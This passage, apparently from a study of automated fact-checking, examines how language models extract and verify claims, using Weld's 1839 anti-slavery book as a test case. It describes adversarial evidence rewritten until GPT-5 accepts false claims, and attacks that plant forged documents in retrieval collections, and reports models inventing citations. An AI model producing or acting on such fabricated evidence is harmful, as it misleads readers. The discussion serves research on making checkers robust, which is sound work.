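*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the core of a claim from its conditions. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments", the core is that France has 64.5 million people, and the year and the exclusion are "qualifiers". The program checks each part separately, so a wrong year doesn't lead it to reject the whole claim. This would suit Weld's extracts, where the transcription misdates a Memphis notice to 1338 but may otherwise be accurate. A qualifier can also record where a claim came from.

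On 200 AI-written answers covering many subjects, one AI judge rated 98.5 per cent of TriQua's claims faithful and 95.4 per cent understandable on their own. The figures for VeriScore were 97.0 and 98.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspected from examples that VeriScore sometimes made claims more self-contained by adding details that weren't in the text. These scores can't be compared directly with Claimify's, because the texts and the judge were different. Splitting claims isn't always worthwhile. When the claims were short and the evidence was already supplied, a model that judged each claim whole did better overall than TriQua, VeriScore or a third system that splits claims.

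Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, added a step in which the model lists relations such as attribution, cause and negation before it splits a sentence. They trained a small model by rewarding it when its claims led a separate checker to the right verdict and when they met a list of quality criteria. Over six tests, its claims gave an average F1 score of 71.75 per cent in later checking, against 65.5 for FActScore's. (An F1 score combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.) The model produced about 8 claims per text, compared with FActScore's 23, which included trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

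When Magomere and colleagues left out the quality criteria and the initial training on good examples, the model split sentences less and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. A program trained only to get verdicts right may therefore learn to leave complicated claims whole, which would make it poorly suited to reading Weld.

### Weld's iron collars

Weld lists what he will prove in a single sentence of more than 250 words that uses "often" six times. In one clause, he writes that slaves "are often made to wear round their necks iron collars armed with prongs". We can apply Claimify's rules to this clause by hand.

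In the selection step, the program should drop "barbarous inhumanity" from the start of the sentence and keep the claim about the collars. But it might discard the whole sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson told their human annotators that a sentence usually contains no checkable claim if it only introduces the examples after it, and Weld's list introduces a book of examples. A program that followed this guideline would extract claims about collars from individual advertisements but lose the claim that masters used them often.

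Claimify could also drop only the word "often". One worked example in its selection prompt changes a statement that AI "is frequently discussed" in a certain context to say that it "is discussed" there. The same edit would reduce Weld's clause to "slaves are made to wear iron collars", which one genuine notice would be enough to support. Elsewhere Claimify's prompts keep the word "mostly", so it is hard to predict whether it would keep "often".

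Researchers disagree about what to do with vague words. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) requires the model to keep a claim as vague as the text or omit it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) counts a claim as verifiable only if it avoids vague terms, but accepts an ambiguous or subjective term that implies a measurable tendency, as "often" arguably does. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) classes anything "excessively broad or unmeasurable" as unverifiable. For Weld, the best course is to keep "often" and mark the claim as a rate with no stated threshold. Omitting the claim would leave one of his boldest statements unchecked, and deleting "often" would make it too easy to confirm.

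"They" clearly means slaves in the United States, but "often" could mean that many slaves wore collars or that some wore them repeatedly. Under Claimify's prompt, vagueness does not count as ambiguity, but "often" seems to be both vague and ambiguous here. If the program classified the sentence as one whose meaning readers would not agree on, it would reject all 250 words, including the clear parts.

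Suppose it gets past this. Splitting the clause and the two that follow it gives six claims:

- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves wear pronged iron collars round their necks.
- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves drag heavy chains at their feet while working in the field.
- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves drag weights at their feet while working in the field.
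- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves wear yokes.
- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves wear bolls.
- [Masters] in the United States [in 1839] often make slaves wear iron horns.

The brackets matter because Weld did not say who put the irons on, and it could sometimes have been a jailer. The first claim should stay whole because, if the program split it into "slaves often wear iron collars" and "some iron collars have prongs", a checker could confirm both even if pronged collars were rare. Some programs would not extract the whole list. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most four claims per sentence, which is reasonable for a chatbot's answer but would miss most of this sentence.

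Attribution causes the last difficulty. If the program writes "Weld claimed that masters often use iron collars", a checker can mark this supported by opening Weld's book, and will have learned nothing about collars. If it leaves Weld out, a careless checker may cite Weld's book as the evidence. The same problem arises with each advertisement. Weld printed James R. Green's notice for Squire, the man with a chain round his neck, and it yields several claims that need different evidence:

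| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Weld's book reproduces a notice by James R. Green from the *Beacon* of 23 August 1838 | A copy of the book |
| The *Beacon* printed that notice on that date | The newspaper |
| Green wrote that Squire had a chain locked round his neck | The full text of the notice |
| Squire had a chain locked round his neck | The notice, given Green's reasons to be accurate, and any other record of Squire |
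| Masters often locked irons round slaves' necks | A count with a suitable denominator |

A program that merges the second claim with the fourth treats "a newspaper printed X" as "X happened". That is fairly safe here, because Green wanted Squire found. It would have been a serious mistake with the reasons newspapers gave for lynchings, which Wells called "alleged". *From Articles to Premises* (2026) uses a model to label each extracted premise as a quote, statistic, document, context or other. Labels like these could show a checker that most of Weld's evidence is what somebody wrote.

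### What makes advocacy harder

Claims are relatively easy to extract from Weld's list, because most of it describes objects and injuries. Elsewhere in the Introduction he calls slaveholders robbers and plunderers. These words both describe and condemn, so a program that deletes them as opinion also deletes the claim that masters took slaves' earnings. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model to find the event, statistic or other factual anchor on which a claim depends and copy it word for word, which at least lets a reader see the original wording.

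Weld often argues by mocking his opponents. "He can make you go without your liberty, but never without a shirt", he writes of the supposedly kind master. A program that read this literally would extract the claim that masters always give their slaves shirts, which is the opposite of what Weld meant. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* tells its model to copy claims exactly, without interpreting them, even if they are implausible. This makes sense for AI-written answers, since a model that corrected an error would hide it from the checker. But a program has to interpret an ironic sentence before it can extract the intended claim.

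Factual claims in rhetorical questions are easy to miss. Weld asks who disbelieves in the atrocities of Ovando, Pizarro and Cortez merely because these men assured the Spanish court that their rule was kind. He is asserting that they committed atrocities and gave these assurances, and a historian could check both claims. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded questions from their scoring, so we don't know how well Claimify extracts claims from them.

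A sentence may also presuppose a fact. Weld says that slave traders tried to rebut "Clarkson's proofs of their cruelties" with speeches, affidavits and pamphlets. His main claim is about the traders' response, but the phrase presupposes that Clarkson had proved the cruelties. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a language model listed what political texts only implied, so programs can look for such claims. However, a program that infers more is also more likely to attribute to Weld something he never meant.

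Quotations within quotations are harder for a program to handle. Weld reports his opponents as saying that Northern visitors come back from the South testifying to the slaves' kind treatment, and that the slaves themselves confirm it. If a program drops the attribution to his opponents, Weld appears to be defending slavery. TriQua could record both the opponents and the visitors as sources for "slaves are treated kindly", but its qualifiers can modify only the core of a claim, not one another, so they alone would not show who was quoting whom.

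Finally, Weld words moral claims as facts. "Every man knows that slavery is a curse" contains a moral judgement and a factual claim that everyone shares it. A program should separate the two and send only the factual claim to a checker. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) uses prompts that classify a claim as "Factual" if the text asserts it as a fact, and as unverifiable only if it is cut short or depends on a picture or video. Read literally, these prompts would classify "slavery is a curse" as factual and verifiable.

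### Tests on argumentative text

Researchers in argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, have worked on this separation for years. In *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, Park and Cardie (2014) sorted statements into three groups by the support they needed. Unverifiable statements needed a reason, verifiable statements about the writer's personal experience had optional evidence, and other verifiable statements needed evidence. The distinction between reasons and evidence is useful for moral advocacy, but making evidence optional for personal experience would be a mistake, because nearly everything in James Williams's narrative was a report of personal experience.

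Recent tests of language models give mixed results. The most encouraging is *Peerify* (2026), which extracts factual claims from scientists' reviews of each other's papers, which mix criticism, advice and opinion. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 score of 0.915. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 0.707. Its precision was 0.889, so it seldom extracted a wrong claim, but it must have missed about four in ten of the right ones. The researchers used it anyway because it was cheaper to run. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) found the opposite fault in three mid-sized models, which tended to find more claims per sentence in scholarly papers than human annotators did.

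Results on public debate are poorer. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 tasks, one of which uses five labels, including "fact", from a later dataset by Park and Cardie. GPT-4.1 did best on argument mining but averaged only 0.597 over 16 tasks, partly because some tasks require a program to mark exactly the same stretch of text as a human did. In separate reasoning tasks, emotional language caused errors. One model, given a sentence about pets left "homeless and hungry" by "lousy people", analysed the sentence's logic and missed the appeal to emotion.

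*Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (2026) tested four small models on text from the German parliament, its health committee and government press conferences. Even with lenient scoring, finding the argumentative passages was "still a seriously challenging task". Some models had particular trouble with contributions that contained no argument.

All these models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, which would probably do better. Nobody can say how much better, because there seems to be no benchmark for extracting claims from moral advocacy. Somebody could build one by having historians extract claims from Weld and Fitzhugh by hand. Including both authors would show whether a program's extractions are more charitable to one side.

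### Who chooses what to check

ClaimBuster's approach requires someone to decide which claims are worth checking, and Metropolitansky and Larson agree with earlier researchers that such judgements are subjective. Human fact-checkers have faced the same complaint. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They argued that these practices rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate.

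They also criticised how fact-checkers select statements. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that their evidence suffered from selection bias, because they had sampled organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Her reply weakens their evidence about how fact-checkers behave, but it doesn't show that regular fact-checkers choose statements fairly or remove the need for a separate verdict on each fact in a statement.

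Amazeen's argument also relied on fact-checkers' tendency to agree with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth could. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* cites a study in which three American organisations' verdicts overwhelmingly agreed. But it also reports Chloe Lim's finding that only 77 statements appeared in both PolitiFact's 1,178 checks and the *Washington Post*'s 325. So readers of the two could have got very different impressions of which politicians lie, even if every verdict was right.

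Extracting every claim answers part of this criticism. A program that splits Weld's sentences gives each factual claim its own verdict, so nobody can discredit his book by checking only its three worst errors. It can also label predictions and causal claims, which Uscinski wanted people to distinguish from verifiable facts, though labelling a causal claim doesn't establish whether it is true.

Someone still has to choose which books to run the program on. Extracting every claim from Weld and none from Fitzhugh would be as one-sided by machine as by hand. The extraction rules also affect which sentences are counted as containing claims. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, SAFE found claims in 98.7 per cent of the sentences and VeriScore in only 40.4 per cent of the same ones.

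Counting the true claims in a complete list can also mislead, because the percentage depends on how finely the program splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about California's ban on plastic bags could yield the claim "California exists". Each of Weld's advertisements contains a name, a place and a date, so hundreds of small correct facts could make the book 95 per cent true even if its claim about how often masters used collars were false.

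To avoid this, the program has to work out which claims Weld's conclusion depends on and report those first. That requires a judgement about what matters, and critics fault fact-checkers for similar judgements. If the program also publishes the full list, an opponent can at least see which claims it ranked low and argue for ranking them higher.

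## Checking the claims by machine

Extraction produces a list of claims without establishing which are true. One claim on the list is that the *Beacon* of Greensborough, Alabama, printed James R. Green's notice for Squire on 23 August 1838. A program checks this claim by much the same steps as a historian would.

It starts with questions that evidence could answer, such as whether that issue of the *Beacon* survives and what Green wrote in it. Then it searches for passages. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so it finds "Squire" easily but could miss an iron collar that an advertiser called a "band". A semantic search compares passages by meaning, using numbers that a model computes for each text, so it might find the band. Many systems run both and merge the results.

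Next, the program should assess how reliable each source is, including whether its author knew about Squire only through Weld. A language model then compares the best passages with the claim. Finally, the program gives a verdict (supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence) and cites the passages it is based on.

A model can reason correctly from the right evidence and still record the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have done for their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly that, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted. But the model entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because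 no passage supported the claim. Anyone who saw only the final verdict would have assumed that the search had failed.

### Scores on real claims

The early benchmarks made it easy to search for evidence. FEVER (2018) pairs claims derived from Wikipedia with the sentences that support or refute them, so a program only has to search Wikipedia. SAFE, a Google system from 2024, checks each fact in an AI-written answer by sending queries to Google Search. Its verdicts matched those of human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts. When its designers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76.

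AVeriTeC (2023) uses claims that people really made. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and about 1,000 web articles per claim for programs to search. One of AVeriTeC's four verdicts is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

The best recent result on AVeriTeC covered here comes from Chen, He and Li (2026), *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. They turned the guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions for a model to use while checking claims. With the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their system gave the right verdict on 76.9 per cent of 491 claims, compared with 73.9 per cent without the instructions. In a test on 199 claims, other models had to search the open web, using only pages older than the claim. The instructions helped more in this test, but accuracy was only 47 to 63 per cent.

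A correct verdict can rest on bad evidence. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC counted a verdict only if the program had also found enough of the facts that human fact-checkers had used. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner scored only 0.33 on 1,000 new claims. The measure is harsh because a program could lose marks for finding different but equally good evidence. The rules also allowed less than a minute per claim. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar competition on claims that combine text and images, in which the winning score was 0.5455.

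Commercial chatbots do much better on narrow questions about prominent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports, with web search on. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 per cent right. In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 per cent.

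Chatbots did worse in other tests. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the American capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, even though they could search the web. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Answering a question about an election may require several facts and some judgement about which ones matter, whereas each BBC question was about a single detail.

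Most of the failures seem to come from searching. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70 per cent of the errors in their test to retrieving the wrong source or failing to find a relevant one. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same 293 claims twice, first against small collections of evidence that human annotators had picked out and then against the full collections, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate searches, in which a model planned its questions or fed one answer into the next query, did not recover the loss. The study used one fairly small model, so the best models of late 2026 might gain more from a longer search.

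Questions that assume an unchecked claim also cause errors. When Suzgun and colleagues put subtle false premises into questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, depending on the chatbot, and chatbots accepted the invented facts up to 64 per cent of the time. A program checking whether Green chained Squire should ask what Green's notice says, not why Green chained him, because the second question assumes that he did.

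Another weakness of these benchmarks for our purposes is that most of their claims are false. A program that answered "false" every time would be right on 68 per cent of one set of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims. Fact-checkers mostly investigate statements that look suspicious, but many of Weld's extracts are probably genuine. A program that is good at detecting false claims may be poor at recognising true ones.

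Some correction systems do little to confirm accurate claims. Users of the social network X can attach Community Notes to posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that these posts were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its software never shows notes of that kind. To give campaigners credit for their facts, a checker has to report "supported" as readily as "refuted".

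### Old print and handwriting

Suzgun and colleagues point out that BBC articles are unusually easy to find, and that chatbots would probably do worse with obscure sources. An Alabama newspaper from 1838 is a very obscure source, and a program can't search it until somebody has photographed the pages and turned the pictures into text.

Two projects have done much of this work. Chronicling America, run by the Library of Congress, provides images and machine-read text of millions of American newspaper pages free online. Freedom on the Move, based at Cornell University, collects runaway advertisements, which volunteers transcribe and describe. Such a database could supply the denominator that Weld lacked, though any rate would depend on which newspapers survived and which of those the project covered.

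Software has traditionally been worst at reading names and numbers, which a checker needs most. In 2009 Simon Tanner and colleagues measured the accuracy of the machine-read text of the British Library's nineteenth-century newspapers. The software had read 78 per cent of words correctly, but only about 63 per cent of words that began with a capital letter and 64 per cent of groups of digits. A reader can often guess a garbled verb from the rest of the sentence, but not a surname or date.

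Newer models are much better at reading text, even handwriting. In 2024 a team led by the Canadian historian Mark Humphries tested general-purpose language models on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got between 9 and 16 per cent of words wrong at the first attempt. When the researchers had a model correct an existing transcription, the error rate fell to as low as 3.5 per cent. Models have improved since, but muster rolls are probably harder than letters, because a list of sailors' names provides little context.

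A failed search is weaker evidence that a notice doesn't exist when the software misreads more names. Suppose a program looks for a notice that contains both "Fogle" and "Cohen", as the advertisement for Jim did. If the software reads 63 per cent of names correctly and its errors are independent, the search has only a 40 per cent chance of finding the notice when it is in the collection. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that the notice existed should still be about 71 per cent sure after the search finds nothing. If the software reads 96.5 per cent of names correctly, he should be only about 22 per cent sure. Both figures assume that the collection includes the right issue, which is often the bigger doubt.

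Better models also make errors that are harder to spot. When older software can't read a smudged word, it tends to print gibberish, which readers can easily notice. A language model may print a plausible word instead. It might silently correct the misprint "1338" in the online copy of Weld's book to "1838", which would be right but would hide that the copy has errors. For any name, date or number on which a verdict depends, the program should show the user the image as well as the transcription.

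### When the evidence comes from the advocate

A program that searches the web for Squire may find many pages about him, all based on Weld's book. If it treats them as independent sources, it will use Weld's own account to confirm his claim, without checking the *Beacon*.

This kind of repetition has already spread an error about Clarkson. Museum and teaching pages often contain the claim that he interviewed 20,000 sailors, but he wrote in a footnote only that he had obtained their names and knew what had happened to them. A program that counted the pages repeating the claim would mark it "supported". It would have to check Clarkson's book to detect that the interviews are a later embellishment.

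In tests on recent claims, models readily relied on existing verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already judged. Web search helped OpenAI's models considerably, but 44 to 59 per cent of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, scores rose by 233 per cent on average. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that picked the right summary could copy the answer. This method may be a good way to tell the public what PolitiFact found, but it does not test whether PolitiFact was right.

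According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the automated process behind CheckThat!, a long-running series of fact-checking competitions, includes a search for existing fact-checks of a claim. This saves work, but a program that relies only on an earlier check repeats any mistake in it.

A model can also repeat the advocate's claims without searching. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could settle many claims from what they had learned in training. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested how far such knowledge depends on recognising the story. They had a model judge claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names of people, places and organisations hidden. The share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42 per cent to 13 per cent. Hiding the names also makes a claim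 vaguer, which could explain some of the drop. But the share rose for an older model that could not have learned how the events turned out, so memory probably explains a good part of the drop.

Weld's book is old and free online, so it is very likely in a large model's training data. Anything such a model outputs about Squire may therefore come from the book.

Lu and Setiawan also compared evidence available when a claim was made with evidence that included later pages. Adding the later pages raised accuracy from 78.2 to 84.4 per cent, and Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. They consider this a flaw in benchmarks, since people checking a new claim can't use evidence that hasn't been published yet. For historical claims, later evidence is useful if it draws on independent records, as Hank Trent's research on James Williams did.

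A program should therefore trace every passage back to its source. Sometimes a footnote names the source. Shared mistakes can also reveal it, because a page that dates the Memphis notice to 1338 almost certainly copied the faulty transcription. The program can then group the passages by source, count each group once, and answer "supported" only if at least one group does not go back to Weld.

Search tools normally favour prominent pages, which makes it harder to trace a claim to its source. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. A search for an Alabama planter will probably turn up encyclopedias and teaching sites before a scanned newspaper.

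### Fabricated and altered evidence

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested what happens when the evidence is fabricated. They had a language model write false claims based on real news articles, along with supporting evidence for each. A second model criticised the evidence for seeming inauthentic, and a third rewrote it in response, for up to five rounds. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first piece of evidence for it was a chatty comment from someone who expected to be offline that day. By the third round, the evidence had become a report on Chile's national television in which local astronomers explained the danger.

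GPT-5 rated its belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and Wan and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or less as correctly rejecting it. For the hardest claims, the results were:

| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | False claims it rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3% |
| First draft | 99.0% |
| After one round of rewriting | 38.8% |
| After three rounds | 25.6% |
| After five rounds | 24.6% |

Crude fabrications made GPT-5 slightly more likely to reject a false claim, but fabrications rewritten just once fooled it most of the time. The effect was smaller but still large for false claims that had really circulated. GPT-5 rejected 96 per cent of these when given no evidence and 54 per cent after five rounds.

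The prompt asked GPT-5 to judge from the evidence provided, so we can't tell how well it would have done if it had looked for the broadcast. Under similar conditions, human experts who were told to avoid outside sources found 89.5 per cent of a sample of the fabricated evidence credible. James Williams's narrative also became more convincing with every name he supplied. A program has to treat "a television report said so" as another claim to check, and look for the report.

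Wan and colleagues tried a different defence. Before GPT-5 saw the evidence, another model described how it was meant to influence readers and added a warning. With warnings written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 rejected 64 per cent of the hardest claims after three rounds of rewriting, up from 26 per cent. However, the model was instructed to issue a warning if the evidence "implies that the claim is true", which genuine evidence also does. Fogle's advertisement implies that Jim was telling the truth, so it would also get a warning. Since all the claims in the experiment were false, its results can't show how often such warnings would lead a model to reject something true. This is a serious gap for moral advocacy, because accurate campaigners also mean to persuade.

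*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tests how damaged evidence affects models' accuracy. Shah took fact-checking articles on 190 claims in each of four languages, removed any sentence that gave away the verdict, and then deleted, replaced or altered some of the rest. With the English articles otherwise intact, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right on 80 per cent of the claims. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when she deleted some of the most relevant sentences, and to 22 per cent when she instead altered details in them, or 17 per cent with heavier editing.

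Shah counted only "refuted" as a right answer. That is a little harsh for the deletion test, where "not enough evidence" may be correct because the evidence has been removed. Wrong answers about the altered articles are also hard to hold against the model, since even a careful reading of an altered article will reproduce the false claim. The only way to find the alteration is to compare the article with another copy, so Weld's offer to let people see his newspapers matters a great deal.

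A forger can also interfere before the model reads anything. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that plant false documents in the collections a checker searches, or make such documents rank higher in the results. Someone could do this to an archive of old newspapers by uploading a forged scan. A stable archive that records who supplied each image would make this harder, and a second copy of the newspaper in another library would probably expose the forgery.

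### Invented citations and the politics of sources

Models can also invent evidence. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving material that AI had made up or was suspected of making up. It also reports that the newest models from four leading companies made unsupported statements at rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent on a public leaderboard. The problem persists even when a model is given the source document.

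An ordinary program can catch many invented quotations by searching the cited document for the exact words. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built such a check into one of their systems. A matching quotation can still mislead, as the shortened sentence from Jefferson's letter did, so someone has to read the text around it. With old newspapers, the check must allow for misread characters, or it will reject genuine quotations.

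The choice of sources may introduce a political slant. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited highly rated sources whose audiences leaned left. Much of this lean came from citations of PolitiFact, but it remained when they excluded that site. They could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search engines or the available sources. A program that cites left-leaning newspapers could still give accurate verdicts. Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search*, put 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation to four chatbots and found that the quality of sources also varied between products. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

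A 2025 study provides more direct evidence that a name can change a model's judgement. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, of the University of Zurich, asked four language models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts. The models mostly gave similar ratings when no author was given. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, the ratings fell, even those from the Chinese model DeepSeek. The ratings measured agreement with opinions, so the effect on plain factual claims may well be smaller.

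Telling a model to ignore the author may not be enough. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's judgement moved towards a score it had been shown, even after an instruction to disregard the score. Leaving the name out is safer. A program can check whether women dragged coal carts underground without being given the name of whoever cited the report, Fitzhugh or Marx. Its designers could also run the check twice, once with each name attached, and treat any difference between the verdicts as a fault in the program.

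Some claims can't be checked without the name, such as the claim that Green wrote the notice. The advocate's identity also matters when checking whether a source is independent of him. So it may be best to use one model to trace the sources and another, which isn't told who made the claim, to compare the sources with the claim.

### When to answer "not enough evidence"

Programs are especially bad at deciding when to withhold judgement. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

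Models sometimes give a verdict without the relevant evidence, and they also decline to answer when they have it. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave models only passages about other claims. The models should have declined to answer, but they still gave a verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of claims, possibly from memory. When the relevant passages were included, a model with 27 billion parameters was right on 156 of 300 claims, while a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 186. The larger model declined to answer far more often and was no more accurate when it did answer.

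An example from Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to set the standard of proof. The claim was that 52 per cent of Nigeria's population lived in cities. A basic system found estimates of 53 to 54 per cent and accepted the claim, which matched the human verdict. The system with AFP's guidelines required an official figure for 2020, couldn't find one, and answered "not enough evidence". An estimate within two points was surely good enough here, though it wouldn't be for a claim that the figure had risen by one point in a year.

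The other claim was that the American judge Amy Coney Barrett had made a remark about stupid questions at her confirmation hearing. The basic system found that she had used no notes and treated this as support for the claim. The system with the guidelines found no record of the remark and correctly answered "refuted". This inference was safe only because the hearing was public and well recorded. A program that reasoned the same way about Weld would have wrongly concluded that he invented the passage that Paulding cut from his reprint. If a program fails to find an old quotation, it should usually answer "not enough evidence" until it has searched every edition.

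A machine can now check premises about the contents of a surviving document well, provided that it can reach a readable image of the document. Examples are the wording of Green's notice and the text of Article 273 of the Louisiana Civil Code. It can check premises about events nearly as well when somebody recorded them at the time and had reason to be accurate, as with the date of Peter Green's death.

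A machine could add most to Weld's work by calculating rates, because no abolitionist had time to count every surviving notice that mentions irons. Someone should still read a random sample of the notices to estimate how many the program missed or misclassified. Even then, the count would cover only advertised runaways, so the verdict on Weld's claim about slaves in general would probably still be "not enough evidence".

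For most claims about causes and states of mind, a program can collect relevant evidence but probably won't find a passage that settles them. A historian's statement that power makes people cruel is an opinion, even if its wording closely matches Weld's.

"Not enough evidence" is also the right verdict when everything the program has found traces back to the advocate, or when the search would probably have missed the evidence even if it existed. The program should report which of these applies and what would change the verdict, so that readers can tell whether a source is lost or the search was careless. For example, if no copy of the *Beacon* of 23 August 1838 survives, the program should report that Weld printed the notice, that it could not confirm the original, and that the missing issue would settle the question.

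## True claims that still mislead

Before the 2020 American election, the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline did not mention that there were only nine, seven of them for Trump. Jennifer Allen, who studies misinformation, gives this example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A program checking the headline would have had to label it "supported", although many readers must have imagined far more than nine ballots.

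### Omission, emphasis and comparison

A text is misleading if it leads an ordinary reader to a false belief, even if every claim in it is true. A checker therefore has to know something about the text's readers, as well as about the world, to judge whether it misleads. For example, the headline would not have misled someone who already knew that there were nine ballots.

A text misleads by omission when it leaves out a fact that would have changed the reader's conclusion. Every text leaves out nearly everything, so most omissions are harmless.

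An argument misleads by emphasis when it includes a relevant fact but few readers will notice that fact or give it enough weight. For example, a newspaper can put an alarming suggestion in the headline and the doubts about it in the tenth paragraph.

A true claim can mislead when it leads readers to compare a figure with an unsuitable benchmark. For example, a merchant could have pointed out that captives on slave ships died at a much lower rate than the crews. This would have invited people to conclude that captains looked after their captives well, even though the crews had much less immunity to malaria.

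In all these cases, the reader infers something the text never states, such as "there were thousands of ballots". Once somebody writes that belief down, a checker can test it like any other claim.

### Paltering

In January 1998, an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and he replied, "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his answer true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, in which a person stays silent and lets a mistaken belief stand.

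In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or claim there had never been any, and 55 per cent chose the lie. Others could either admit the problems or reply that the car had started perfectly the week before in freezing weather, and 71 per cent chose this palter, a true statement that misleads. More people chose the palter even though it gave them a 60 per cent chance of a one-dollar bonus, compared with 80 per cent for the lie.

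Another experiment tested whether paltering works. Eighty students played the owners of a piece of land that was worth much more for commercial use than for housing. Trained assistants played the buyers, who all planned to build commercially. When the students asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and the rest paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

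| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the buyer would build commercially | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, and the small differences could be due to chance. Once the sellers knew the truth, they distrusted palterers and liars about equally. In later experiments, people who paltered judged their own conduct more kindly than their targets judged it, presumably because they could tell themselves that every word was true.

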